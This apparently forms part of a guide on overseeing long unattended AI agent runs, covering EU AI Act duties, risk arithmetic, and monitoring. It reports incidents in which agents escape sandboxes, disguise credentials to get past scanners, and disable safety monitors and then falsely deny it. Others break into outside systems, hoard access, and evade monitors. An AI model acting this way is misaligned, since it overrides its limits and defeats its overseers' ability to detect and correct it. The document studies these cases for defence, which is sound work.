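The last step, checking for leftover jobs, takes longer than it seems. If a leftover job runs once an hour, an operator who watches for ten minutes has an 83% chance of missing it. To catch a nightly job, someone has to watch for at least 24 hours. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the model family had shut down, but on 29 July, ten days after responders had begun stopping the evaluation, it found and stopped another, little-used version.

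The logs may also be too long for people to read. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

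A restart should need separate approval from someone who has read the earlier alerts, knows how the run got past its limits, and has tested that the same route no longer works. OpenAI closed the routes it had found by 6 July, but the agents found another. A run that has deliberately worked around its limits is therefore safer to restart with fewer permissions and closer monitoring, even after the known routes are closed.

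### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs and have a way to be stopped. These include systems used to select job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure, and some AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants overnight normally would.

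The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work. A company that builds its own recruitment agent can be both.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
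| 14, human oversight | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this |
| 26, duties of deployers | Deployer | Competent, trained people with the necessary authority and support oversee the system; the deployer monitors it, keeps its logs for at least six months and suspends use if it may present a serious risk |

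Article 14 calls for the system to stop in a safe state, so a button that only ends the main process may not be enough. If the recruitment agent has sent rejections to half of the applicants, a safe stop also has to prevent queued emails from going out and record who has already received a rejection. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans as an option but doesn't require one in every case.

An on-call engineer who has to find a manager before stopping a run at 3 a.m. may not have the authority that Article 26 requires. The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't set a maximum response time or limit how long a system may run unattended, so the operator has to justify the arrangement.

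Ordinary log rotation could break the six-month rule. The failing program in an earlier example writes 17 gigabytes of logs a day, so a 1-gigabyte limit would start deleting the oldest entries in under an hour and a half. The records the Act covers therefore need separate storage. An agent that produces 50 megabytes of these records a night needs only about 9 gigabytes to keep six months' worth.

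EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

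## Safety questions raised by unattended time

The EU AI Act sets no limit on how long a system may run unattended, so an operator who wants to extend a run from 8 hours to 72 has to judge how much risk the extra hours add. The risk per hour may stay constant, in which case a longer run only gives more time for something to go wrong. But it could also rise, because an agent that has worked for two days may have lost instructions, collected passwords or spent hours trying to get past an obstacle.

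### More hours or more dangerous hours

Suppose a run has a constant 0.1% chance per hour of a serious fault, such as an agent attacking a system it has no permission to touch. The chance of at least one such fault in 72 hours is 1 − 0.999⁷², or about 7%. Dividing the work into nine 8-hour runs doesn't change this, because the total number of hours is the same.

If the hourly chance of a serious fault starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points every hour, it reaches 0.81% in the last hour of a 72-hour run. The whole run then has a 28% chance of a serious fault. Nine 8-hour runs have a combined chance of 9%, provided that each run starts again at 0.1%. Limiting run length therefore makes faults rarer only if the risk rises during a run and a restart lowers it again.

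Shorter runs can still reduce the damage if someone inspects the work after each one. If h is the hourly chance of a fault and L is the length of the run in hours, a fault occurs with a probability of about hL and lasts an average of L/2 hours before the run ends. The expected time with an undiscovered fault is therefore about hL²/2 per run. If h is constant at 0.1%, that is 2.6 hours for one 72-hour run and a total of 0.29 hours for nine 8-hour runs.

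Unattended hours are only a rough measure of exposure to risk, because models work at different speeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network without help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. If the danger comes from what an agent does, the newer model poses the same danger in about a third of the time. Operators who replace a model should therefore compare actions per run as well as hours.

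Some dangers decrease the longer a system runs. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error in a failed run usually comes within the first few steps, so the first hour may be the worst for misunderstandings. Arguments that danger increases with time are based on persistence, drift from instructions and accumulated access.

### Agents that don't give up

If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time, and one that makes up to 100 attempts gets through about 63% of the time. The chance per attempt stays the same in this example, but the total risk grows as long as the agent keeps trying. The chance per attempt can also rise, because an agent may learn from its failures. In AISI's tests, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and combined what they learned from different systems.

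OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when their sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one internal OpenAI test, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few training steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, which is public. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its work. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the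 submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

An agent may also persist because it has no way to stop. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the target of a hacking exercise, which made the task impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and looked for other ways to finish. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The model broke into another organisation's machine, apparently believing this was part of the exercise.

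AISI had a similar experience with a misconfigured task that no model could solve. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but both are a reason to give the agent a command for ending the run and to test it beforehand, since an agent can't follow an instruction to stop if it has no working way to do so.

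In the same series of tests, all five models broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between rule-breaking and capability, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. The rates are per run, so they don't show whether a model becomes more likely to break the rules as a run goes on.

### Drift and accumulated access

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. The long-running model stayed within its limits for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember instructions. This is the most direct evidence that the danger per hour can rise as a run goes on, although OpenAI gives no rates. The finding is also consistent with the experiments in which agents lost instructions when the harness summarised their history.

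An agent can also remember an instruction and apply it too broadly. The AZB's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Weakened Internal Safety Monitoring Systems* describes two cases from October 2026. On 3 October, an agent suppressed automatic security alerts because it thought an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to them. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, and afterwards wrongly denied doing so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

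OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for justifications. Whatever the cause, neither agent could have done this if its account had lacked permission to change the monitor.

An agent's access tends to grow during a run because it finds keys, creates accounts and opens connections, and rarely gives any of them up. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 found one password, used it to become an administrator and then collected more credentials. In July 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run the model deliberately left its own GitHub login where other agents in the same test could find and use it.

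A fault in the 60th hour can do more damage than the same fault in the first, even if it is no more likely. Restarting with new credentials removes the access the run held, but not any accounts or keys it left elsewhere. Later agents used accounts or keys like these to regain administrator access at OpenAI in July.

None of these cases includes a rate of incidents per hour, and several are from hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off. They show that danger can rise the longer an agent runs, but an operator can't use them to estimate how fast it rises for an agent that pays invoices.

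An operator can check whether a system attempts forbidden actions more often as a run goes on by recording the run's age each time the harness blocks one. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 40 blocked actions in their first 8 hours, which is 5 per 1,000 hours. If 200 of these runs last 72 hours and produce 24 blocked actions in their final 8 hours, the rate has tripled to 15 per 1,000 hours. The comparison is fair only if the tasks are similar, since difficult tasks take longer and involve more obstacles.

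### Why OpenAI paused access, and what its new monitor missed

In another incident, OpenAI's long-running model noticed that other systems had solved its problem in private submissions, and it tried to retrieve those submissions. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

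A control that checks one action at a time could have allowed each step, but anyone who read the whole sequence would have understood what was happening. OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like this one, and its pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed the behaviour.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model had done.

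To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal jobs in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started a second coding session in a mode that skips approval requests, although the task didn't need it.
- After a resource disappeared, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to other employees' machines, without a good reason.
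- When its commands kept hanging, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The third miss was harmless only because the command timed out. A severity rating based on the outcome would hide this, so an operator should rate a missed action by the harm it could have done. The second miss combines persistence with a search for more access, the same behaviour that led to the pause.

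OpenAI doesn't say how many jobs it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. It notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same action again, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on the same kind of incident that led to them.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the day it published this, it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement concerned internal use of one model and the break-in happened during an evaluation, so the two don't contradict each other, but a monitor protects only the runs it covers.

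### Monitoring is getting harder

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well others can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests, that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report on the same tests, that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

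The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. They still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for monitoring long runs. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

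Another test examined whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with the safeguards off, could escape simulated sandboxes without triggering a monitor that had access only to actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

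Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, trials without failures are weaker evidence than they seem. In a trial of 500 runs, a 96% rate would leave 20 in which the model never raised the question. Even if none of those 20 failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in such runs would be 14%. Counting only those runs is pessimistic, since a model may consider that it is being tested and behave no differently.

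A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Monitors should check claims like "this is only a test" against the run's written terms, because accepting such a justification could let an attack through.

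AISI stopped the July runs within about an hour of an alert from its network monitoring about a connection through an anonymising service. The alert didn't depend on the model's reasoning or honesty. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

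In August, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

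METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

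If a system is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that protection weakens with each more capable model. An operator who has left an agent alone for a year without an incident should therefore ask whether the safeguards worked or the agent simply couldn't do much harm. The log of blocked actions helps answer this. If it is empty, nothing has tested the safeguards outside the operator's own trials.

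### The cost of finding out afterwards

By early October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find out how far this activity went, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI describes models using internet access in ways it hadn't intended, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик*, puts the review's cost at half a million dollars a day and adds that more organisations may receive notices.

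Fifty petabytes would be a billion nights of records at the 50 megabytes a night in an earlier example. The work such a review takes depends on how much the company has recorded and hardly at all on how many incidents there were.

A review can also miss incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These included the January incident with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August, while preparing material for METR.

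Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search was wrong about which runs had internet access. If the firewall records every outside connection with the number of the run that made it, the operator can check this without a model.

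### How often people should check

Requiring a person to approve every action would prevent an agent from deleting a database in nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS. But tired reviewers start to approve actions automatically, and the agent can't work overnight. If checks are rare, people can give each one their full attention, but a fault has longer to do damage.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code choose to let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

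That is plausible, but it applies only to people who are there to watch. Someone who switches off approvals and goes to bed is neither approving the system's actions nor watching them. Most of the data also comes from short turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Three months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of their tool calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Both figures are a model's estimates from limited context, averaged over very different agents. At 0.8%, a run of 200 actions would contain one or two irreversible ones. A person could give those full attention before approving them and leave the rest to software.

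Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. The agent at PocketOS mistook its deletion for a change to a test system, and OpenAI's model published its result by a route that was supposed to be closed. The harness should therefore require approval for every kind of action that could be irreversible, such as any deletion or outside message, even if the agent describes it as harmless.

For harm that builds up gradually, the operator can calculate how often to check. Let c be the cost of a check, λ the hourly chance of a fault, H the damage per hour while nobody notices it, and T the time between checks. If every check finds the fault, the average detection delay is T/2, and the hourly cost is

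c/T + λHT/2

This has the same form as the checkpoint calculation, and the cheapest interval between checks is T = √(2c/(λH)). With c = $20, λ = 0.1% and H = $1,000, that is 6.3 hours, so one check in the middle of the night would nearly be enough. If the damage, H, is $100,000 an hour, the interval falls to 38 minutes. Nobody can check carefully that often all night, so software has to do it.

The same trade-off applies to the software. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

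### What prevention, watching and shorter runs can stop

The next table compares three ways of limiting harm. Prevention means that the agent lacks the permission or the connection it would need.

| Harm | Prevention | Watching | Shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes data in seconds | Stops it | Too late | No help |
| It keeps trying to get past a barrier | Delays it, and stops it if the barrier holds | Stops it if someone responds in time | Stop it if the limit comes first |
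| It loses an instruction | Stops actions that the harness also blocks | Works if the monitor has the written terms | Help, because the harness summarises less often |
| It collects credentials | Short expiry times limit their use | Works if the monitor sees each login | Help if each run gets new credentials and leaves none behind |
| It builds on a wrong figure for hours | No help while it uses only permitted actions | Works if the check uses different evidence | Help if someone checks the work between runs |
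| It hides what it is doing | Works whatever the agent writes | Unreliable, especially if the monitor reads only the agent's text | Only limit the time it has |

Prevention also gives people time to respond. OpenAI's model took an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox. If a monitor had paged someone at the first attempt, and that person had stopped the run within 30 minutes, the result would have stayed private.

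GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through the simulated network in AISI's test, even though no people were defending it and a configuration mistake had made the attack easier. That would leave plenty of time for a 30-minute response. But GPT-6 Astra had taken 42.6 hours on the same network, so the operator has to remeasure how long the barriers last for each new model.
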